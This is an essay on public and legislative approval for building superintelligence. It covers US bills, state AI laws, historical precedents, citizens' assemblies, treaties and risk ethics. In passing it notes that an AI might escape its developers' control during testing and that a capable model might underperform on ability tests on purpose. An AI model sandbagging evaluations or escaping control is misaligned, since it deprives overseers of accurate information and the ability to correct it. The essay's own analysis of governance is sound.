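When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong.

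Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to Landes, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. The two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce them again.

Democratic leaders will then decide which bills reach the floor, so a recorded vote in the House will be much more likely. Passing the ban would be far harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who rejects a slowdown, could veto the result. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republican votes.

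Democrats also disagree with each other. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that, as Common Dreams reported, would produce only voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

Republicans are more likely to support a bill like the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley sponsored. The Energy Department would test advanced AI, and a company that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the department would have to assess superintelligence and develop options, including nationalization, for extreme cases. Congress would learn much more about what the companies were building but would have to decide separately whether to allow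 it.

Congress has not voted in favour of superintelligence. A resolution introduced in the Senate in November 2025 would affirm the importance of American AI "dominance", but BillTrack50's *A resolution affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage* (2025) lists it as in committee and gives no date for its passage. The defence policy act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI. This is far less than the Manhattan Project-like programme that the US-China Commission had recommended funding.

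### What the enacted laws do instead

The main laws on frontier AI regulate how developers go about their work:

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Largest fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Strictest rules apply to models presumed risky above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
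| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall on companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

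Illinois has also passed a law about how frontier developers must proceed.

None of these laws requires a company to ask permission before building superintelligence. The EU AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator refuse, because the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But this power applies mainly to models that companies sell or release in Europe, so it probably wouldn't cover a superintelligence that a company built in Nevada and kept in-house for research.

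Legislators have also been willing to ban uses of AI that they think are wrong. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46, prohibits several, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have fitted the form of the law if legislators had wanted one.

New York came closer to letting the state block a model's release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a frontier model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law relies on developers publishing plans and reporting incidents. Even the stricter version would have applied only after a company had built the model.

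### An accord without a vote

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police" through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

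Congress did not vote on the accord. The accord does badly on most of the five-part test, because the executives had a say over their own obligations and can stop complying at any time. It might still make AI safer, since an auditor who finds a serious problem can embarrass a company into fixing it. A voluntary promise also takes less time than a statute. But the signatories agreed on how to manage the work, and nobody outside the negotiations had a chance to say it should not go ahead.

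The accord's name could also mislead people. A week before the signing, Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", and the federal office for AI standards is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If Congress renews the office's funding of about $10 million a year, the budget will contain the words "super intelligence", but members will have voted for an office that writes standards for AI in general. The reverse happened with the atomic bomb, which Congress funded under headings that did not mention it.

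### Can Washington stop the states from refusing?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but some of its members have tried to stop states from passing their own. They have relied on preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

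A bill in September proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state laws, but it remained in committee, according to BillTrack50 (2025). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing one.

There are good reasons to want one national rule, since fifty different sets of tests would be expensive and a catastrophe in one state would affect others. The draft "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would set up a federal system for frontier developers, with independent organizations to verify their work. Its definitions include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and whoever decides what is acceptable would have much of the power over how much risk companies may take.

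The dispute matters for superintelligence because California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If its legislature voted to ban superintelligence, several of the leading companies would have to stop, move or go to court. A federal law that replaced the states' power to impose such bans with a national licensing system would move the decision to the federal government. A federal law that only blocked the states would leave Congress as the only American legislature able to refuse superintelligence, and Congress would not have considered whether to do so.

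### Does silence count as permission?

Defenders of the AI companies can argue that legislators know what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build. The companies say so on their websites, their executives testify in Congress, and 70 British lawmakers objected in a letter. If a legislature knows this and lets the work continue, perhaps it has approved the work.

American courts have sometimes treated legislative silence as consent. Before 1910, presidents had closed public land to private claims at least 252 times without a statute that allowed it. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had known about this practice for decades and had in effect consented. But Congress could see what it was accepting in that case. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is no established practice of building them for Congress to have accepted. The Court has also become more cautious about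 interpreting silence, and in 1990 it warned that "several equally tenable inferences" can be drawn from a failure to act.

The better argument relies on the laws that legislatures did pass. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority to regulate tobacco, partly because Congress had passed six laws on smoking since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. By the same reasoning, a state that tells companies how to report accidents with frontier models has accepted that they will build them.

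That description fits what California and New York have done about today's models fairly well, but it fits superintelligence much less well. When Congress began to regulate cigarettes, they had been on sale for generations, and members knew roughly how many people smoking killed. A legislator who voted in 2025 to require incident reports was thinking about systems somewhat better than the ones she had used. She could support the law because she wanted safer chatbots, or because she hoped the reports would one day lead her colleagues to ban something stronger.

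In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for silence to count as consent. His example is a chairman who tells his board that a meeting will move to another day, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented because they knew he was asking, had a definite time in which to answer, and could object easily without suffering much for it. If he had only mumbled the new date in the corridor, their silence would not have counted as consent.

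No one has asked all the members of Congress or the British Parliament to decide on superintelligence by a set date, and those who wanted to object have found it difficult. In Washington, a committee chairman can decline to take up the Sanders-Casar bill. In Britain, a single MP can block Sobel's bill on a Friday afternoon, when most other MPs are in their constituencies.

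## How could a public decision on superintelligence be made?

Today a company is allowed to build superintelligence unless a legislature stops it, so any delay in voting helps the company. A law could reverse this by banning superintelligence until a vote allows it. Legislators, all voters, or a panel of citizens could cast that vote, and countries could also bind each other by treaty.

| Procedure | Question | Who answers | After a yes | After a no |
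| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute and licence | May this company build this system? | The national legislature | A regulator issues a licence, with conditions | The ban stays |
| Referendum | Should a law allowing superintelligence take effect? | Every voter in one country | The law takes effect | The ban stays |
| Citizens' body | Is the risk acceptable, and on what conditions? | A panel, usually drawn by lot | Building may start, if those in power promised to follow the panel | Building waits, on the same condition |
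| Treaty | Should our country join an agreement to hold back superintelligence? | Governments and legislatures | The country is bound once enough others join | The country stays free to build |

A yes to the treaty restrains development, while in the other three rows a yes permits it.

### A ban that only a vote can lift

The United States once had a law of roughly this kind for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the House passed by 265 votes to 79, gave the federal government a monopoly on fissionable material and on the plants that produce it. Because reactors produce plutonium, private companies could not own them. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could license other uses only after sending Congress a report on their social, economic and international effects and waiting 90 days while Congress was in session.

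Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let them build and own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. No commercial nuclear power station was yet running in the United States, so elected representatives decided on the technology in advance and could have refused it. However, senators spent much of their long debate on whether public utilities or private companies should sell the electricity.

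Under that single approval, the Commission and its successor licensed more than a hundred power reactors, none of which needed another vote in Congress. The Commission was also supposed to promote the industry it licensed, a conflict of interest that Congress ended only in 1974 by splitting it up. A law on superintelligence could avoid giving such a broad approval by requiring a vote on each named system, or at least on the first few.

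The 1946 Act also left the government free to develop nuclear weapons. In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, though the Commission's scientific advisers had recommended against a crash programme and Congress had not voted on whether to build the weapon. A ban on superintelligence that covered only companies would still allow a government programme like The Project. Sobel's bill avoids this by binding the Crown.

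People who want superintelligence built would also object that, under a default ban, a committee chairman could keep the ban in place by never scheduling a vote, much as he can now block a ban. Congress avoided this problem in a 1982 law that let Nevada veto a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, gave Congress 90 days of session to override the veto, and stopped committees from blocking a vote on the override. Both chambers overrode Nevada in 2002. A superintelligence law could likewise set a date by which members must vote on each licence application. Nevadans might point out that people living near a site can still be outvoted under this procedure.

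### Austria votes on a finished power station

By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but its politicians disagreed about whether to switch it on. Parliament passed a law allowing it to start and put that law to a binding referendum on 5 November. The no side won 50.5% of the 3.2 million valid votes, a margin of about 30,000. The plant never produced nuclear power. A month after the vote, parliament banned nuclear power stations unless another referendum approved them, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution.

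Austrians could reject their nuclear power station altogether, unlike the townspeople who could only choose the paint. They did so late and at great expense, but the reactor was harmless while they decided. A finished superintelligence might be harder to leave switched off. Spies could steal it, and if it had already escaped its developers' control during testing, a vote against it would come too late. A referendum on superintelligence would therefore have to be held before training, when voters would know much less about the system than Austrians knew about their reactor.

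The result may also have depended on opposition to Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. He had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they liked the plant. The margin was so small that 15,000 people voting no for this reason would have been enough to change the outcome. Kreisky stayed in office and won a bigger majority the following year.

Austrians could not vote on their neighbours' reactors. Over 900,000 of them signed a petition calling for their government to block Czech entry into the European Union unless the nuclear plant at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the border, closed. The Czech Republic joined in 2004, and Temelín is still running. An Austrian vote against superintelligence would similarly not stop other countries from building it, and distance from a datacenter would protect Austrians less than distance from a reactor does.

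In a referendum on 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, against the recommendation of the government and parliament. The measure won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. It allowed research to continue so that scientists could study the risks. In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the genetically modified plants already in commercial use. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has done so several times without another national vote.

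The research did not address every reason for the ban. Many Swiss farmers liked being able to sell their produce as free of genetic engineering, and consumers saw no urgent need to lift the ban. The public may likewise have reasons for refusing superintelligence that safety research would not address, such as wanting to keep their jobs. A supporter of superintelligence could read the Swiss case as a warning that temporary bans do not end, whatever scientists find, but may be overlooking these other reasons.

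A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so the large cantons cannot outvote all the small ones. A world referendum could similarly require a majority of people and a majority of countries. The United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution provides no way to hold a binding one, although Californians could vote on a state ban.

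### Eight people in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared an epidemic. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it. It also had the city manager appoint eight residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

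The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the federal ones, and the council wrote the recommendations into law the next month. The board could only advise, but its advice mattered much more than the companies' public-input exercises did, because the experiments were on hold until the board gave it and the council could have banned the research.

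Observer argues that clear rules then attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge, where Kendall Square became a centre of the industry. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, despite common fears that they would. It is harder to show that they attracted it, since companies may have come to be near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard.

The board's weakness was that its decisions applied only in Cambridge. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site with the kind of maximum-containment laboratory that Cambridge did not allow. A decision on superintelligence would need to come from a body with a much wider jurisdiction.

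### The stag hunt

In a September 2026 essay, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The companies and their allies in government use the race with China to argue against regulation at home, so ending that race would take away their best excuse.

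Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them could catch a hare alone, which is a worse meal but a certain one. In their telling, no hunter prefers the hare, and each chases it only if he stops trusting the others to wait. The stag represents AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

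Some invented numbers show why this matters. They give the value to one country of each combination of choices:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing down will race, but it will slow down without being forced if it becomes convinced that the chance is 80%.

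If winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it is better than slowing down together. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, even if the rival is certain to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each player that the other will slow down doesn't help. Someone would have to penalize racing or change what the players think winning is worth.

So the proposal depends partly on whether the leaders would race to build superintelligence even if they trusted each other. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he prefers winning to mutual restraint. He might value winning much less if he came to believe that the winner could lose control of its own AI, but then evidence about the danger would have changed his mind, not trust in Beijing.

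Amodei's position fits the stag hunt better. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) notes that he would let companies in democracies slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. He is willing to wait for China to cooperate, but only while America could still win the race if China refused. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

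### Who would trust the assembly?

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so this arrangement would do little to reassure a rival company, and even less to reassure the Chinese government.

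Choosing an assembly by lot has the advantage that neither the US nor the Chinese government could pick its members. But members without technical expertise could not tell whether a datacenter was secretly training a new model, so they would rely on inspectors. If both governments trusted the inspectors, it is less clear why they would also need the assembly. International nuclear inspectors have worked in rival countries for decades without such an assembly.

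The assembly would be more useful for deciding what the inspectors cannot, such as how much risk is acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) similarly argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident because this takes speed and special expertise, and may involve information too dangerous to share.

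Seats in a global assembly would be hard to allocate. If a 1,000-member assembly matched the world's population, about 170 members would come from China and 42 from the United States. Congress would probably object to letting 958 people from other countries decide how fast American companies could move. Giving Americans more seats might win over Congress, but the assembly would no longer represent the world's population proportionally. The Chinese government could also punish Chinese members for their votes, so the ballot would at least have to be secret.

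A month before the joint essay, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a separate and more detailed plan for a global AI constitution, in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. This could produce a first draft within months.
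2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible, and feed their results into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

The first stage would put the companies in charge of collecting and summarizing opinions about what they may build. Landemore recognizes that chatbots are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. But she thinks only the companies can reach so many people quickly, and the later stages are supposed to correct the companies' mistakes.

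The resulting constitution would be binding only in the sense that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint research or chip supplies. Losing access to chips would worry Brazil more than the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips. On the five-part test, this assembly does far better on who decides than on binding force. It might work by giving legislatures a text to adopt, as many countries did with parts of the Universal Declaration over the following decades, but stopping a training run this way would be slow.

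*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) described an earlier version, in which the United Nations would also commission a global assembly. Groups including "leaders in A.I." would have designed and organized it, whereas the 2026 joint proposal requires independence from AI companies. That is an improvement, because whoever designs an assembly influences which questions it answers.

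Some groundwork exists. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organizers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make such deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject.

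In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore makes the wider argument that randomly chosen citizens should replace elected politicians. The Nation's review, *Can We Save Democracy?*, objects that she would rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". With 1,000 seats for more than eight billion people, each person would have about a one in eight million chance of taking part. Everyone else would have no vote and no one they could remove from office. The objection would largely not apply to an assembly that considered one subject and put its conclusions to a referendum.

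### A panel of 100 or a panel of 1,000?

Landemore writes in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that assemblies chosen by lot come to resemble the public "when large enough". The size needed depends on how closely the public is divided. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a 100-person council to choose model constitutions, so 100 is a realistic size to test.

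Suppose 55% of the public opposes building superintelligence and 45% supports it. Organizers draw a panel at random, everyone they invite accepts, and the panel votes before any discussion. The share opposed will vary from one draw to the next, with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*) for a panel of *n* people. The margin of error, which covers 95% of draws, is about twice that. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the panel's majority differs from the public's.

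| | Panel of 100 | Panel of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of error | ± 9.8 points | ± 3.1 points |
| Chance of a majority for building | 13.5% | 0.07% |
| Chance of a tie | 4.8% | 0.02% |

The small panel would approve something the public opposes about once in seven or eight draws, and the large one about once in 1,500. But if the public were as closely divided as Austria was over Zwentendorf, even a panel of 1,000 would choose the losing side about 37% of the time, so a question that close would have to be decided by a national vote.

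Requiring more than a simple majority can help prevent a small panel from approving superintelligence when most of the public opposes it. If approval requires 60 votes out of 100 and 55% of the public is opposed, the chance that the panel approves falls to about one in 500. But if 55% of the public is in favour, the panel would still refuse about four times out of five. This may be the right trade-off if a refusal can be reconsidered the following year and building superintelligence cannot be undone.

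Real panels are not perfectly random, and making them larger does not fix that. In 2024 the Taiwanese government recruited a panel on online fraud by sending text messages to 200,000 random numbers. According to Tang, it then chose a group of 447 respondents that statistically matched the population. Even if a panel matches the population on age and region, people who reply to government text messages may think differently from people who delete them.

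Before the panel's discussions, many of its 447 members wanted the government to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that support fell by 27.5 points after members weighed the drawbacks, and that nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, new anti-fraud legislation addressed some of the panel's concerns.

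A shift of 27.5 points is almost three times the margin of error for a panel of 100. After deliberation, the panel estimates what the public would think if everybody had attended the same sessions, rather than what the public thinks now. That may be a better guide to policy, but a panel majority that differs from the public's is then no longer simply "the wrong majority". If a panel began 55% opposed to superintelligence and finished 60% in favour, its members might have learned something, or a charming expert might have persuaded them. Running several separate panels with different briefers would help to show which had happened. Tang claims that panels of 1,000 and 10,000 tend to agree, but points out that with only 10,000 seats for the whole world, most people were never invited.

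People outside a citizens' assembly still have to live with the result, so there is a good case for letting them confirm it by referendum. Ireland did this for abortion. In 2017, 64% of its citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The questions differed, but the assembly's views were evidently close to the public's.

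An assembly's discussion rules matter as much as its size. In Taiwan each table of ten had to find something everyone could live with, so, as Tang explains, "the most drastic proposals never rise above the table level". This rule is excellent for writing anti-fraud policy, but for superintelligence it would have the same weakness as Polis and probably remove both "never build it" and "build it now". The assembly would therefore have to vote separately on whether to build superintelligence.

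### Treaties and the people outside them

Each country decides for itself whether to join a treaty, and the treaty's text sets how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force because some of those 44 have not. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification in 1999, China has signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

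The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have taken effect years ago under a weaker ratification rule, but without most of the countries whose tests mattered. The drafters of a superintelligence treaty would face the same choice. If every country able to build superintelligence must ratify, just over a third of the US Senate could block the treaty for everyone. If any 50 countries were enough, the treaty could take effect without the United States or China, but it would not bind them.

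The test ban has had more influence than its legal status suggests. In the first 25 years of this century, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. Fear of being the first to resume testing probably helped, as did a worldwide network of sensors that can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test. Training an AI produces no seismic signal, so countries would find it harder to trust an unratified ban on superintelligence.

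According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 senators in January. A treaty needs 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, so a legislature would decide there too, but Chinese voters cannot replace its members in a competitive election.

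People whose governments take no part in the decision have even less say. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while administering the islands for the United Nations. After fallout from a 1954 test made islanders ill, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the explosions, but the tests continued for four more years. The Marshallese could not vote in elections for Congress, which could vote on funding for the tests.

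Much of Southeast Asia could be in a milder version of this position. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) argues that the region will use American and Chinese AI in its banks and public services but is excluded from the talks between Washington and Beijing. If those talks produced a treaty on superintelligence, Indonesia's parliament could be asked to accept or reject the finished text, but rejecting it would not stop the United States or China from building superintelligence.

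A global citizens' assembly could fill part of this gap, because it can seat an Indonesian or a Marshall Islander regardless of what their government decides. This may be a stronger argument for the Landemore-Tang proposal than the stag hunt. The assembly's members would still need someone with power to listen to them, just as the petitioners needed in 1954. A treaty could meet that need by requiring governments to get the assembly's approval before they lift a ban.

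### When is the vote due?

All four procedures need a rule for when they apply. Austria had a finished building ready to be switched on, and Harvard had plans for a laboratory. AI improves a little with each model, so people may never all agree that the next one will be a superintelligence.

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act left it to the Commission to judge when a use of atomic energy was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value" and to report this to Congress. Somebody would have to make a similar judgement about AI, and people who follow the field already disagree. In November, Wang announced that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams connects his post to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's AI. A month earlier, The Jakarta Post had written that superintelligence "does not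 exist today", and that Trump's vague use of the term let governments avoid committing to a technical definition.

At L4 of the Democracy Levels proposed by Ovadya and colleagues, a preset condition would trigger a vote, so the vote would not depend on anyone in power choosing to call it. But somebody would still have to write that condition.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and a regulator can check it before training begins. But the same ability takes less computing power every year. Suppose that a law requires a vote on any system trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. After four years, a company could match that system with one eighty-first of the computing power, about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, without a vote. Lowering the limit every year would help if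 the reductions kept pace with the improvements in methods.

Tests of ability measure something closer to what people care about, but they can only be run on a model the company has already built, and a capable model might do badly on purpose. A vote held before the model is built would therefore have to depend on a forecast of what it will be able to do, and the people best placed to make that forecast are employees of the company that wants to build it.

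Another possible trigger for a vote is the point at which AI takes over AI research. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference panel that began with a scenario for 2027. Early in that year, AI agents write most of the code while humans design the experiments, and more of the work is automated as the year goes on. A law could require a vote once AI does half of the research, but that could mean half of the code, half of the experiments or half of the good ideas. A company that wanted to avoid the vote could also ask its staff to approve each experiment with a click and count the work as human.

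If the law requires a vote only when a model is much more capable than the one before, a company can also avoid a vote by improving its models in small steps. It could release ten models in a row, each 10% better than the one before on whatever scale the law uses. None would trigger a vote, but the last would be about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded all ten. The law should instead compare each new model with the last one that the public or its representatives approved.

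Voting on fixed dates would avoid some of these arguments. Stanger describes small AI systems for libraries and similar institutions that would retire on a set date, perhaps after three years, unless a local board voted to renew them. Frontier licences could expire in the same way, so that a legislature had to vote every year on how far companies may go, whether or not anyone claimed that superintelligence was near. A company could still build superintelligence between two votes, so each year's limit would have to be low enough that nobody could get from there to superintelligence in twelve months. If AI research sped up as much as that conference panel imagined, this might mean voting every few months, or setting the limit below the level of models already on sale.

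## Does building superintelligence need public permission?

A ban on superintelligence that only a vote can lift puts the burden of winning approval on those who want to build it. This requirement is fair only if builders owe the public a chance to refuse. Philosophers have debated similar duties for decades, mostly about everyday technologies such as cars, and some of their arguments apply better to superintelligence than others.

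### Risks to people who never agreed

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was operating on their streets, and others threw rocks or waved guns at the cars. One man's ten-year-old son had nearly been hit by one. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) opens with this case. Passengers in a driverless taxi accept some danger in return for a ride, but a boy in the street is exposed to the danger and gets nothing in return.

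Most people see a moral difference between taking a risk and imposing it on somebody else. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* criticizes utilitarianism for ignoring this difference, since a utilitarian can justify any harm to one person by a large enough benefit to another. The argument from risk starts from the difference:

1. Building superintelligence carries a serious chance of killing people or leaving them powerless.
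2. It is wrong to expose people to such a danger unless they, or someone entitled to act for them, have agreed.
3. Nobody has agreed.

People disagree most about the size of the danger. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none. Even if developers can't tell how dangerous superintelligence would be, they still owe the people it could harm a say in whether to build it.

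The second premise needs a limit. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw this when he asked how small a probability of harm can violate someone's rights. American drivers kill roughly 7,500 pedestrians a year, about one for every 30,000 licensed drivers. If every pedestrian could veto that risk, nobody could drive. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and have tried to solve it by ignoring risks below some threshold or by allowing people to impose risks if they compensate the victims. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both solutions.

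Building superintelligence is easier to judge than driving. A 10% risk of extinction is about 3,000 times the average driver's yearly chance of killing a pedestrian, and it threatens everyone at once. Any threshold that forbids drunk driving would forbid this too. Compensation would not help, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. That rules out Endörfer's compromise for risky activities that benefit society, which is to compensate for the resulting harm because a ban is often indefensible. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that imposing a risk is wrong if the harm exceeds what people could realistically repair. This rule would forbid building superintelligence even at a risk far below 10%, though it might also forbid research on dangerous viruses that leads to vaccines.

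People who impose risks have rights too, and Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to take into account both their rights and those of the people at risk. A driver who needed every pedestrian's agreement would lose much of her freedom. An AI company that had to wait for a vote would lose time, money and perhaps its lead, but it could still sell its existing models.

Justifying a risk to people, whether before or after the outcome is known, is different from getting their agreement. If a neighbour bets your savings on a horse without asking, you haven't agreed to the bet, even if the odds were excellent. A builder of superintelligence might reply that the gamble is good for everyone, including the people who never agreed to it, and some philosophers hold that a risk is acceptable if it can be justified to each person who bears it. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) examines whether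 the justification has to work only beforehand or also once the outcome is known. For example, a vaccine that protects millions and kills one person is easy to justify to everyone in advance, but much harder to justify to the person who is dying of it.

A company that can expose you to grave danger whenever it likes has a kind of mastery over you, even if its engineers turn out to be careful. This objection to the company's power doesn't depend on the risk being as high as 10%.

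### A say for everyone affected

Under a popular principle in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But whom a decision affects depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. To avoid this circle, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the vote should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on many questions could be nearly everybody on earth.

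This result is natural for superintelligence, though it would be odd for a town bypass. It also holds without a catastrophe. A perfectly safe superintelligence that took over most office work would change the life of a bookkeeper in Manila, so she would have a claim to be heard.

Being affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a right to vote on it. In 1974 Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will matter enormously to all four, but none of them gets a vote. The principle that affected people should have a say therefore needs a further premise, that nobody has a right to make the decision alone. The woman has that right because it is her life. A company would have to show that building superintelligence is similarly its own business, which is hard to believe when the machine could transform or end everyone else's life.

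Under a narrower principle, only people who will have to obey a decision get a vote on it. Americans could then decide what American companies may build, but a bookkeeper in Manila would have no vote unless superintelligence ended up governing her too.

### What gives the labs authority?

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) expect that people would let AGI govern them without any AI seizing power, in what they call "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". An AI that does every cognitive task better than most humans would also be better at writing and enforcing rules, so people might first let it run a club or a school, then a government agency, and later let it choose the government's aims.

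For now, a few people at a few companies are making the choice to pursue AGI. Lazar and Pascal argue that these companies' boards cannot represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

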